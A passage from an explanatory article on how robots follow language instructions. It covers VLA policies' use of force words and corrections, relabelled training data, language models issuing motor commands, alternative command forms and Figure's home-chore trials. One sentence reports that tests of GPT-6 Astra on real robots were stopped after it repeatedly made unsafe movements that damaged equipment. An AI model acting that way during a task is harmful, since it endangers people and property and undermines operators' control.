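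The rate matters more when someone corrects a robot as it moves. At 39 bits a second, a syllable takes about 0.13 to 0.2 seconds, so a six-syllable correction takes about a second. The robot carries out about 50 commands in that time, and the gripper may already have passed the mug's handle. A person can ask the robot to pause first, but if the mug starts to slip, the robot has to react without waiting for an instruction.

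### Force, timing and appearance

Some features of a movement would be hard to describe even with unlimited time. Most people can pick up a mug without knowing how many newtons they apply or the exact angle of their grip. *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025) notes that tasks involving contact often depend on subconscious knowledge that people struggle to put into words. Its example is someone who tells a patient to move "gently forward" while guiding them with a supportive push. In the study, ten participants translated phrases into forces and forces into phrases.

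An instruction about timing can be clear but still hard to follow. To "let go when the mug touches the shelf", the policy has to detect the contact, perhaps from a change in force that the cameras cannot show. The standard for a well-folded shirt is hard to state, because most people recognise a neat fold when they see one but could not list which wrinkles are acceptable.

Force is easier to study because sensors can measure it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile-VLA*, trained a robot to move a USB plug from one socket to another, using 100 demonstrations labelled as soft and 100 labelled as hard. The operators used a handheld gripper with touch sensors, because people who steer a robot remotely usually cannot feel what it touches. The policy started from π0, but it also takes in touch readings and outputs a target force $F_{\text{target}}$ along with a target position $P_{\text{target}}$.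 When the measured force is too far from the target, a controller adjusts the position:

$$P = P_{\text{target}} + K\,(F_{\text{target}} - F_{\text{measured}}),$$

where $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the plug presses too lightly against the socket, for example, the hand moves a little further forward. The policy only has to turn the adverb into a target force, and the controller then maintains that force through sensor feedback.

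The researchers also trained the robot to insert a charger using instructions that contained no force-related words, then used those words in the test.

| Task and adverb | Adverb used in training for this task | Force with Tactile-VLA | Force with π0, without touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB, "softly" | Yes | 0.51 N | 2.41 N |
| USB, "gently" | No | 0.75 N | 2.35 N |
| USB, "firmly" | No | 1.98 N | 2.72 N |
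| USB, "hard" | Yes | 2.57 N | 2.68 N |
| USB, "harder" | No | 2.94 N | 2.29 N |
| Charger, "softly" | No | 4.68 N | 6.61 N |
| Charger, "hard" | No | 9.13 N | 5.69 N |

π0 hardly varied its force with the USB plug, and it pushed the charger harder when told to do so softly. Tactile-VLA put even the unfamiliar adverbs in a sensible order, probably because its pretrained language model already related them to the familiar ones. But "softly" meant 4.68 newtons for the charger, nearly twice what "hard" meant for the USB plug. An adverb specifies a point on a scale, and the policy has to infer the scale from the task. A user who needs the force to stay below 3 newtons would have to give the number.

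Other results show that handling things gently is also physically harder. In *Tabero* (2026), a policy told to act "firmly" or "tightly" gripped with an average of 32.4 newtons and succeeded 86% of the time. With "gently" or "softly", it used 3.7 newtons and succeeded 52% of the time. Two adverbs absent from its training, "lightly" and "forcefully", produced 14.5 and 18.1 newtons. The order is right, but the forces differ by only 3.6 newtons even though the words have nearly opposite meanings.

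*Tacinf* (2026) used "gently" and "softly" as labels for both 25% and 10% of full grip force. Success fell sharply at 10% because stable contact is hard to keep with such a light grip. The same words therefore covered forces different enough to affect whether the robot succeeded.

Most robot data have no labels of this kind. *TaF-VLA* (2026) describes the lack of language about touch as a common limitation of manipulation datasets, and uses a language model to add force-related instructions to its own dataset. In one of its tasks, cleaning a whiteboard, the robot has to keep steady pressure and compensate for sideways forces so that the eraser doesn't skip. "Press steadily" is a reasonable instruction for this task, but the robot needs touch feedback to follow it.

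### Corrections that policies do not use

Many How-level instructions are easy to put into words, such as "move further to the right before closing the gripper". To find out whether policies use them, Park and colleagues tested five VLAs on four simulated pick-and-place tasks. Whenever a policy failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and wrote a correction for that failure. The researchers checked 50 corrections; 44 identified the real cause, and all 50 could be carried out.

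They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting position. In one condition the policy received the correction, and in another it received an inverted version, such as "left" instead of "right". A third condition changed only the random numbers the policy uses to generate actions. A policy that uses corrections well should succeed most often with the real correction and least often with the inverted one.

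| Second attempt | Three general VLAs (390 failures) | Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correction | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Inverted correction | 11.8% | 3.4% |

The general VLAs did barely better with good corrections than with opposite ones, and much worse than with none. The new random numbers used in plain retries don't explain why retrying without corrections worked better. When the corrected attempts also used new random numbers instead of keeping the old ones, the five policies together still recovered only 10.8% of failures, compared with 20.9% for plain retries.

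Park and colleagues recovered 19.7% of failures by adding a neutral sentence that told the policy to follow the instruction and succeed, so the extra text was not the main problem either. The content of the corrections therefore seems to have disrupted the policies without guiding them.

Advice during an attempt did not help much either. When a vision-language model monitored the robot and added a correction after detecting a failure, the general VLAs' average success rate fell slightly, from 69.4% to 68.2%. When the model gave a new instruction every eight steps, the rate fell to 56.5%. Some of this advice may have been wrong, so the corrections based on videos of complete failures are stronger evidence.

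### Labels for each part of a movement

Park and colleagues suspected that the training labels were responsible. A standard robot dataset labels each recording with one instruction, which stays the same while the arm reaches for a carrot, grips it, lifts it and lowers it. The policy can therefore use the instruction as a code for the task.

To test this, the researchers kept the recorded motions and added new labels. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a sentence for each segment of a recording, based on existing annotations of the robot's movements. For example, one describes lowering the gripper over a spoon to grasping height and closing it. In total, it wrote 272,662 sentences for 43,771 recordings. The researchers then trained each of the five VLAs with the segment labels, and a control version with only the original instructions.

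They measured the effect by comparing the arm's path under a correction with its path under the inverted correction. If the correction says "left" and the inverted one says "right", the first path should be further to the left. The paths differed in the expected direction in 84% of episodes for policies trained with segment labels and in 53% for the controls; chance is about 50%. The median difference between the paths was 1.74 cm with segment labels and 0.15 cm without.

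However, following the direction did not consistently lead to success. Policies trained with segment labels recovered 12.1% of failures with corrections and 14.4% with plain retries. This may be partly because these tasks don't require advice, since many failures disappear with another try. The labels did make frequent advice less harmful. It lowered success by 2.0 percentage points on average instead of 13.1.

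### SIMPLER-IN

Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark in which some of the information needed for success appears only in the instruction. It has three tasks:

- In *Path*, invisible barriers block one side of a carrot and the way to the plate. The instruction states which side is open.
- In *Grasp*, the instruction states which end of the carrot to hold.
- In *Place*, the instruction states which half of a towel to put a spoon on.

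Each policy had 24 attempts per task. In *Grasp* and *Place*, a policy that ignored the extra instruction would still comply with it in about half of its successful attempts.

| Task | Controls: task success | Successes that followed the instruction | Segment labels: task success | Successes that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Path* | 8.3% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |
| *Grasp* | 50.0% | 46.7% | 42.5% | 35.3% |
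| *Place* | 23.3% | 46.4% | 37.5% | 44.4% |

In *Path*, every successful attempt got the carrot onto the plate by passing over a barrier only 6 cm tall. In the other two tasks, even the policies trained with segment labels did no better than chance.

The wording of the segment labels may explain this. About 84% mention a direction of motion, but only 0.24% mention the far or near part of something, and only 0.004%, or about 11 sentences, identify part of an object by its colour. The policies seem to have learned mainly the kind of advice that was common in their training. A robot trained this way might move left when told to but ignore "take the mug by the handle".

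The results support the idea that training data are a major cause, but they come from one simulated arm, one dataset and short tasks. Because the segment labels both varied the instruction during an episode and added details about how to move, it is also unclear which change mattered more.

### Language models that output motor commands

Another approach is to have a general-purpose language model control the robot directly, without a robot policy. *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models* (2023) tried this by giving a model, with no additional training, a record of the robot's past observations and actions and having it output the next action. Hu and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A language model can combine skills such as "find the mug" and "pick up the mug" because their descriptions have meaning, but a single joint angle usually means little on its own. They also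 describe a model that wrote 1 when a robot's foot should touch the floor and 0 when it should not. Researchers had tested both approaches only on four-legged robots.

*Ground Manipulator Primitive Tasks to Executable Actions using Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to turn a task description into target positions and forces, and the arm's own controller to compute the motor commands.

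In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at several levels of control. Real-time control of a legged robot would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model computed its next command. Even so, no model could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Several models did better by writing a control program, which kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

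When the models controlled the hand of a simulated arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. They did much better with a cursor that they could move around the camera image to find out what was at a point and how far away it was. On ten tasks, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, so much of the difficulty was in locating objects accurately.

### How much CaP-X depends on ready-made functions

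A program can call functions that other people have written, so it is hard to tell how much of a robot's success comes from the language model. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12 models and seven simulated tasks. In the easiest version, the models could call functions for whole actions such as grasping an object, and the simulator supplied exact object positions. In the hardest version, the models had to combine basic functions for finding objects in an image, measuring depth, planning a grasp and calculating the joint angles for a given hand position.

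Average success fell steadily as the researchers removed this help. With only the basic functions, no model's first program matched the 88.5% success rate of programs written by people, who had the advantage of being able to test and debug their work. Even in the hardest version, the models' programs called a motion planner or a function that calculated joint angles, so the models did not output joint commands themselves.

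Feedback made up for much of the missing help. The models usually improved when they could see error messages and revise their programs. Raw camera images hurt their performance, but it improved when a separate model described the changes in the scene in words. Fu and colleagues combined these descriptions with nine reusable functions extracted from successful programs, and with several candidate programs at each turn. The resulting system, CaP-Agent0, used only basic functions and performed about as well as the human-written programs, or better, on four of the seven tasks.

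Another test compared the program-writing system CaP-Agent0 with the trained policy π0.5 on three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks. When the instruction named a different object from usual, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 14% to 18% of the time and π0.5 at most 1%. When objects swapped positions, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 12% to 26% of the time and π0.5 17% to 38%. CaP-Agent0 was better at acting on a changed instruction, but π0.5 was often better at the familiar task.

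The CaP-X team suggests combining a coding agent for planning and recovery with a VLA for fine motor control, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. Berman and colleagues tested a related combination in which a language model could accept, change or replace a VLA's proposed actions. Every language model made the VLA less successful on 40 familiar tasks, but the strongest models sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

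### Direct control by GPT-6 Astra

A newer model has since done much better without functions for whole actions. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, chose target positions for a robot's two hands. It succeeded 22.5% of the time on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same set-up. The language models received a description of each task and its scoring, which the trained policies did not.

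Astra was better at interpreting instructions than at controlling movement. On open-ended tasks, many of which depended on interpreting an instruction or image, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for DM0.5, the best trained policy. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and DM0.5 17%. The researchers stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment.

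Part of this weakness came from the set-up. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) raised Astra's partial-credit score on RoboDojo from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 without training the model. They kept the full history of each attempt, stopped every motion after at most 0.8 seconds so that Astra could check the result, and let it write code to calculate coordinates. They also added estimated depth images, which reduced how often the gripper closed on nothing from 41 times to 16 over 42 episodes.

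Another addition was a short text report of the grip. In one case, the gripper's target was 24% of its full opening, but the fingers stopped at 44% with about 25 newtons of force on each side, which indicated that the robot was holding a tube. Text can therefore describe force precisely if a sensor supplies the figures.

Replacing target positions with named skills such as "pick" and "handover" lowered the score from 38.0 to 34.6. This differs from the CaP-X results, probably because Astra can work out more of the geometry itself. Both studies still used other software to calculate joint movements, which *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) notes is true of this kind of direct control in general.

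Precise movement remains difficult. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on tasks with simple instructions but demanding movements, such as turning and moving an object at the same time, and it succeeded 11.1% of the time. In other tests, it used touch readings to correct its actions, and it completed 40% of trials on real robots without demonstrations. Long computing times still hindered practical use.

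### Which limits might yield to data

The rate of human speech is a fundamental limit that more robot data cannot remove. Better policies can reduce its effect, because a policy that predicts more of the motion from the scene needs fewer words. The slow output of language models is a separate, technical problem that faster computing could reduce.

With suitable data, a policy can learn roughly what "gently" means for a plug or an egg, but a user can never use the word to specify 0.75 newtons rather than 1 newton. A user who knows the right force can give it as a number.

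Descriptions of a scene can lose detail too. When Berman and colleagues replaced camera images with text descriptions, older Claude models improved but newer ones did slightly worse. Apparently the newer models could use visual details that the text left out, while the older ones could not read enough spatial detail from the images. That limitation may also be why the CaP-X models, most of them from 2025, did better with descriptions than with raw images.

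The missing link between How-level words and motion looks like the problem that data is most likely to fix. When Park and colleagues changed only the labels, policies began to move in the stated direction. It is less clear how many kinds of advice developers would have to label. Tactile-VLA could follow "gently" after learning "softly", but policies that had learned "left" and "down" still could not use "by the green end".

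## Commands more precise than a task description

Park and colleagues found that most policies make little use of advice such as "take the mug by the handle". One response is to train policies on other kinds of command that specify more of the motion than a task description but leave the joint movements to the policy.

| Form of command | Example for the mug | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Motion phrase | "Move arm forward", then "close gripper" | The direction of the next movement |
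| Skill with a manner | "Grasp the mug from the side" | How to do one step |
| Gripper path | A line on the camera image from the mug, around a vase, to the shelf | The route, and where to grip and let go |
| Goal sketch | A line drawing with the mug at the left end of the shelf | The final arrangement |
| Subgoal image | A generated picture of the gripper holding the handle | The scene a few seconds from now |
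| Learned vector | A list of numbers that people cannot read | Whatever proved useful in training |
| Demonstration | A recording of someone putting a mug on a shelf | The whole task, by example |

### Motion phrases and relabelled skills

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, added a step between the task and the action. Their model, which has the same design as RT-2, first writes a short phrase $z$ about the next movement, then uses the phrase to choose the action:

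$$\pi(a, z \mid o, \ell) = \pi_h(z \mid o, \ell)\;\pi_l(a \mid o, \ell, z).$$

Given the mug task and a camera image, the model might generate the phrase "move arm forward". It then takes the phrase, the image and the task as input and outputs a motor command.

People were unreliable at labelling recordings with such phrases, partly because the camera angle misled them about the direction of motion, so the researchers wrote a program to derive the phrases from the robot's recorded movements. It matched each direction to a word, dropped small movements and listed the rest by size, which produced more than 2,500 different phrases.

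The phrases help different tasks share data. Picking up a can and pouring from a cup have different names, but the same phrases describe both until the gripper holds the object. On eight difficult kitchen tasks, RT-2 succeeded in 25% of trials and RT-H in 40%. A version of RT-H that replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number did much worse, so the words themselves helped.

A person can also replace the model's phrase while the robot is moving. With such corrections, RT-H succeeded almost every time on the same tasks, whereas Park and colleagues' free-form corrections mostly failed. This may be because RT-H had learned to act on this vocabulary at every step of its training. After further training on 30 corrected episodes per task, RT-H succeeded 63% of the time without help. RT-2's success rate fell from 25% to 13% after training on the same number of episodes, which people had corrected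 by steering the arm remotely. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that remote steering introduced movements too unlike those in the original data.

A phrase such as "move arm left" leaves much of the motion to the policy. Given that phrase, the robot brought a packet to just above a bowl in one scene and fitted a lid onto a jar in another. But if the arm overshoots the bowl, the operator has no phrase for "2 cm less". Finer phrases would give the action step more guidance but would be harder for the model to predict. The model sometimes got stuck after a grasp because it kept predicting "close gripper".

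*STEER* (Smith, Irpan and colleagues, 2024) used larger units. The researchers relabelled existing recordings to show whether the robot had grasped an object from above, from the side or diagonally, and whether it then lifted, turned or placed it. People labelled only about 20 clusters of grasp directions, and a program used these labels to label 70,000 demonstrations. The policy trained on the new labels changed its grip on a can when told to grasp it from the side. RT-1 and OpenVLA, which had learned from the original labels, did not visibly change their grip.

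Pouring was not one of the training tasks, but a person could get the robot to pour with five commands: grasp the cup from the side, lift it, tip it, turn it upright and put it down. This worked in nine of ten trials. A policy trained on RT-H's phrases succeeded in seven of ten, but it needed about 15 commands and constant supervision. The two-trial difference could easily be chance, so the clearer advantage is that the person had less to do.

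This approach is limited because somebody has to choose which aspects of a movement to label. In the mug task, "from the side" rules out gripping the rim from above but doesn't specify the handle, because the labels describe the gripper's direction, not the part of the object it holds.

### Paths drawn on the camera image

A curved route around a vase takes many words to describe but is easy to draw. *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) introduced RT-Trajectory, a policy that takes a drawing instead of a sentence. A line over the first camera image shows the gripper's path, the line's colour shows the order of the movements, and circles mark where the gripper should close and open. A computer made the drawings for training by projecting the gripper's recorded positions onto the image.

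The researchers tested the policy on seven skills it had not been trained on, such as folding a towel and picking up an object from a chair.

| Command | Success on new skills |
|---|---|
| Sentence (RT-2) | 11% |
| Sentence (RT-1) | 17% |
| Picture of the goal | 26% |
| Path | 50% |
| Path with height shown by colour | 67% |

The instruction "fold the towel" is new to a policy trained on picking and placing, but the arm's path is similar to paths it has followed before. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a person drew a path for each scene, which supplied part of the solution. The results show that the policy could carry out new motions when given a rough outline, but not that it could work out those motions without one.

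Height matters because a flat drawing is ambiguous. If a point is $X$ to the side of the camera's line of sight, $Y$ above it and $Z$ in front of the camera, it appears in the image at

$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\right),$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ gives the same position in the image, so a line that seems to end on the shelf could equally end in mid-air in front of it. Adding height to the drawing removes most of this ambiguity.

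A path can also come from a video of someone's hand. With paths from videos, the policy folded a towel in 75% of trials, compared with 25% for a conventional planner that followed the same paths exactly. The paths were wobbly, so it helped that the policy could adjust to the scene. When a language model wrote code to generate straighter paths, the policy picked up objects slightly more often than the planner (89% against 83%) but opened drawers less often (60% against 71%).

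The method assumes a calibrated camera and a fixed robot base. The policy follows the whole line as closely as it can, but the user cannot mark a section, such as the part beside the vase, where the robot must not stray.

### Pictures of the goal

A photograph can show where the mug should end up and which way its handle should point. But it also includes details the user doesn't care about, such as the lighting and the other dishes, and someone has to arrange the scene first.

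In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) used hand-drawn sketches of the finished scene as commands. These sketches can leave out irrelevant objects. They drew 500 sketches of robot scenes and used them to adapt a network that turns photographs into line drawings. The network then converted the final frames of about 80,000 demonstrations into goal sketches for training.

In simple scenes, the sketch-guided policy performed about as well as policies given sentences or photographs. In scenes with distracting objects, people rated its results 1.63 times as high as a photograph-guided policy's for spatial accuracy, and 1.5 times as high for achieving the intended goal. A sketch of the mug on the shelf still doesn't show how to grip it or which route to take.

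A model can also generate the picture from an instruction. SuSIE, the method in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), separates the problem into two parts:

$$g \sim p(g \mid o, \ell), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid o, g).$$

An image-editing model takes the current camera image $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, and produces a subgoal image $g$. A policy then chooses actions that should make the real scene look like $g$. For the mug, the first subgoal image might show the gripper around the handle, and a later one might show the mug above the shelf.

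This division makes more data useful, because the image editor can learn from videos without robot actions and the policy can learn from robot recordings without instructions. π0.7 also accepts subgoal images as part of its prompt.

If the editor draws the gripper around the wrong mug, the policy will try to reproduce that mistake. A policy can also fail when the pictures are correct. Smith and colleagues gave one policy real photographs of each stage of their pouring test. It failed, apparently because it copied the position of the arm in the photographs instead of what had happened to the cup.

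### Vectors passed from a slow model to a fast one

A command from one network to another doesn't have to be something people can understand, like a phrase or a picture. In February 2025 the humanoid robot company Figure announced Helix, a system that uses a learned vector instead. According to the company, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses what matters into one vector. A second network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest vector with new camera images and outputs 200 commands a second for the robot's upper body.

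The large network produces eight vectors a second, so each one guides about 25 motor commands. If the mug starts to slip, the small network can react before the next vector arrives.

Figure trained the two networks together, so training also adjusted what the large network put into the vector to reduce errors in the robot's motion. Nobody had to decide in advance what the vector should describe, such as a grasp angle or a speed. In principle, the vector can carry details that are hard to put into words, if they helped the model reproduce the demonstrations it was trained on.

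However, people can't read or write the vector. If the robot reaches for the wrong mug, an operator can't easily tell whether the large network produced the wrong vector or the small network decoded the right one incorrectly. The operator can only change the original sentence, which is no more precise than before.

### A demonstration used as a prompt

A person can also show the robot what to do. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), from Generalist, a company that develops models for many kinds of robot, describes a policy that takes a single demonstration as part of its input and attempts the task immediately, with no parameter update.

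The demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds and contains sensor readings and movements. A person usually records it with a pair of handheld grippers. GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for the robot's recent observations. For the mug, a person would pick one up with a handheld gripper and place it on a shelf, and the robot would then try to do the same with a mug in a different position.

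| Use of demonstrations | Average success on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| One demonstration as a prompt, no training | 59% |
| About 50 demonstrations (five minutes), ten training updates | 83% |

The tasks were short, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The model could also combine two prompts. Given separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the model did one after the other and added movements that neither demonstration contained. In some cases, it copied a task after watching a person's bare hands through its cameras.

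Generalist did not train the model specifically to learn from prompts and is unsure why it can. The ten training updates changed its parameters by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that training mostly rearranged existing knowledge. A short demonstration probably works similarly, by indicating which familiar movements to use.

This makes it important to know how unfamiliar the tasks were. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese press report from 华尔街见闻, cites a warning from Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, that success from one demonstration depends on how far the task is from the training data. Generalist says it did not add the test tasks to the training data beforehand, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to measure that distance. The company also acknowledges that skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than trained ones.

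Like training demonstrations, a single demonstration used as a prompt leaves unclear which details matter, such as the mug's place on the shelf. A second demonstration with the mug in another place would help, as would a one-sentence instruction.

### One policy that accepts six kinds of command

Different forms of command are useful for different things, which is a reason to train one policy on several. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on six styles of command, all written as text. Positions in the image are written as pairs of numbers from 0 to 255, counted from the left and from the top.

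| Style | Example for the mug |
|---|---|
| Task | "Put the mug on the shelf" |
| Subtask | "Reach for the mug" |
| Atomic motion | "Move left and close the gripper" |
| Gripper trace | "Move along [90, 140], [110, 95], [150, 60]" |
| Point | "Grasp the object at [90, 140]" |
| Combination | "Move right from [90, 140] to put the mug on the shelf at [150, 60]" |

The researchers started with Bridge, a public dataset with 38,000 task labels. Vision models located the objects and the gripper in each recording. Google's Gemini 2.0 then divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and rewrote each one in the different styles, producing nearly two million commands. During training, each frame came with one command chosen at random from those that fitted it. The robot's recorded movements stayed the same.

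To find out what the policy could do with good commands, the researchers had a person watch the robot and issue a new command whenever necessary, but no more than once every two seconds. With all the styles available, the robot succeeded almost every time. They then limited the person to one style at a time:

- *Traces and points* worked best with unfamiliar objects, since the policy didn't need to recognise an object's name.
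- *Atomic motions* worked best for tasks about spatial relations, such as left and right, and were the best single style overall.
- *Tasks and subtasks* were never the best style for any group of tests, but they were reliable for familiar steps such as reaching for a known object.

The command "move left" worked surprisingly well, given how little it specifies. When the gripper was empty, the policy tended to move left and down towards an object, and when the gripper was full, it moved towards somewhere to put the object. This helps if the mug is the only object on the left, but if a bowl is there too, the robot might pick up either.

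### Letting a model choose the command

A user is unlikely to want to send a robot a new command every few seconds, so Chen and colleagues tested two ways for a model to send the commands instead. In one, they trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to look at the scene, write a short explanation of what should happen next, and issue a command. They tried this with steerable versions of OpenVLA and π0.5.

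| Tasks | OpenVLA | π0.5 | Steerable OpenVLA with the trained model | Steerable π0.5 with the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in or on a raised target | 8.3% | 41.6% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Put the toothbrush on the plate (unfamiliar object) | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put the green or pink spoon on the plate or towel | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| All 12 groups of tasks | 50.5% | 61.3% | 84.6% | 83.7% |

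The improvement was largest when the robot had to move in an unusual way or handle something unfamiliar, and small or absent on some familiar tasks. Without the written explanations, the steerable OpenVLA policy succeeded 66.7% of the time. ECoT, an earlier method in which a single policy reasons in words before acting, reached 77.5%. Given standard errors of about four points, the advantage over ordinary OpenVLA is clear, but the advantage over ECoT is uncertain.

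In the other approach, they gave Gemini 3.0 a description of each style's strengths and weaknesses, along with a history of images and commands, and let it choose what to send. The tests used longer tasks, such as sorting food and stuffed toys into different pots. They measured the share of steps completed, which is more lenient than counting only fully completed tasks.

| What directed the robot | Average progress |
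|---|---|
| Task sentence alone, with OpenVLA | 48% |
| Gemini, limited to subtasks | 64% |
| Gemini, choosing the style without written reasoning | 78% |
| Gemini, choosing the style with written reasoning | 84% |

Subtasks alone were not enough for a task that involved grasping a screw. When Gemini gave the command "grasp the screw", the robot picked up a corn cob. Gemini detected the mistake, commanded the robot to release the corn, and repeated "grasp the screw", but the robot picked up the corn again and later a mushroom. Gemini had located the screw but had no way to pass its location to the policy. Average progress on this task was 30% with subtasks alone and 80% when Gemini could also use motions and points.

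Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, which included an instruction to change style if the same kind of command had failed more than once. Gemini therefore did not discover this strategy entirely on its own. The prompt also included a command to return the arm to its starting position, which the subtask-only prompt lacked. The benefits also varied. When stacking pots on a towel, Gemini made 65% progress with written reasoning and 90% without it.

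The policy can only perform movements that appear in its data. Chen and colleagues note that LIBERO's demonstrations are too uniform for their method, because extra labels cannot add behaviours that the demonstrations lack.

### The cost of precision

More precise commands help a robot only if their details are correct. A user can say "Put the mug on the shelf" in a few seconds. Drawing the route takes longer, and choosing a new motion phrase every few seconds is nearly as much work as steering the arm. A second model therefore usually writes the commands, and any errors in them carry over to the robot's actions.

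Several of these experiments suggest that writing the commands is now a major source of failure. RT-H succeeded 40% of the time with its own phrases and almost always with human corrections. In STEER's pouring test, a person directing the policy succeeded in 90% of trials, while Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded in six of ten. Gemini succeeded in eight of ten when its prompt included its own successful programs. In the same study, Gemini sometimes chose the right grasp but named the object in a way that the policy handled badly. The policy was better at grasping a "black and white object" than a "black and white kettle", though the second description is more informative.

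Tasks that need more commands are also more likely to fail. Suppose a model gets each command right 95% of the time, and any wrong command ruins the attempt. Even if the policy carried out every command perfectly, a task with five commands would succeed $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time, and one with 15 commands $0.95^{15} \approx 46\%$. Real systems can do better because the model sees the result of each command and can try to correct it. But correction requires the model to predict accurately what the policy can do, and Chen and colleagues' most common failures came from errors in those predictions. In some cases, Gemini gave a sensible next step, but the policy picked up the object it had just put down.

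It also matters whether the policy still receives the original task. RT-H's action step receives both the task and the phrase, so it can interpret "move arm forward" as part of putting away a mug. Chen and colleagues' policy receives only the current command, so it can't fall back on a habit associated with the task sentence. But if the other model gives it the coordinates of the vase, nothing in its input shows that the user asked for the mug.

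Commands in words or pictures at least let a person catch such an error. RT-H can display its next phrase before the operator decides whether to intervene, and a user could check whether a drawn path would hit the vase before the arm moves. People could then give ordinary instructions most of the time and more precise ones only when the robot is about to do something wrong.

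## How far instruction-following policies generalise

Even a precise command fails if the policy cannot handle an unfamiliar mug, kitchen or robot arm. The early instruction-following policies handled only some kinds of novelty. BC-Z could manage some new combinations of familiar objects and actions, and RT-2 could manage some unfamiliar words but not new movements. Physical Intelligence then tested π0.5 in homes absent from its training data. In its April 2025 announcement of π0.5, the company argued that doing even a simple task in a new setting is a bigger challenge for robots than agility or dexterity.

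Two sets of tests from 2026 show more clearly how far this ability extends. Figure ran hundreds of trials of three chores in unfamiliar homes, and Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on new rooms, wordings, tasks and combinations of task and robot.

### Three chores in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its humanoid robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". The robots ran Helix 2.5, a successor to the Helix system.

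Figure had trained the robots on all three chores with data from other places. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, only the homes and objects were new. An AI model checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the task training data, and people reviewed its findings. The robots also had to use whatever sofas, beds and tables each home had.

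Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any position or messed up the bed. The robot received no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. Figure compared two policies with the same design and task data. One started from random weights, and the other first learned from Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour.

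| Chore | Requirement for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy up toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

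Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. According to a Chinese press report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind, which reduces the risk that the evaluators favoured the newer policy.

The robot handled individual objects more reliably than these totals suggest. If it had the same independent chance $p$ of success with each towel, it would fold all four with probability $p^4$. A total of 62% therefore implies

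$$p = 0.62^{1/4} \approx 0.89.$$

The same calculation for 14 toys gives $0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94$. Tidying may have had the lowest success rate mainly because it gave the robot the most chances to fail.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that two people from other robotics companies were unimpressed. Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday Robotics, objected that the robot fails almost half the time, and that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His company makes a competing home robot, which folded 778 of 785 garments (99%) in the company's own tests. Because that figure is for single garments, it is fairer to compare it with the estimated 89% per towel than with 62%, but 89% is still clearly lower.

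Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, went further and argued that these results show that imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that generalises should work everywhere and every time. But a failure in a new home is evidence of poor generalisation only if the robot would have succeeded in a familiar one. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 homes as the previous version, Helix 02, did at a single site where Figure had collected training data. Many of the failures may therefore come from the difficulty of the chores. This comparison is between two different models, though, so testing Helix 2.5 in familiar homes would measure the effect of novelty more directly.

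The experiment provides good evidence about new scenes and objects but little about language. Figure trained a separate final policy for each chore, so the choice of policy already determined what the robot would do.

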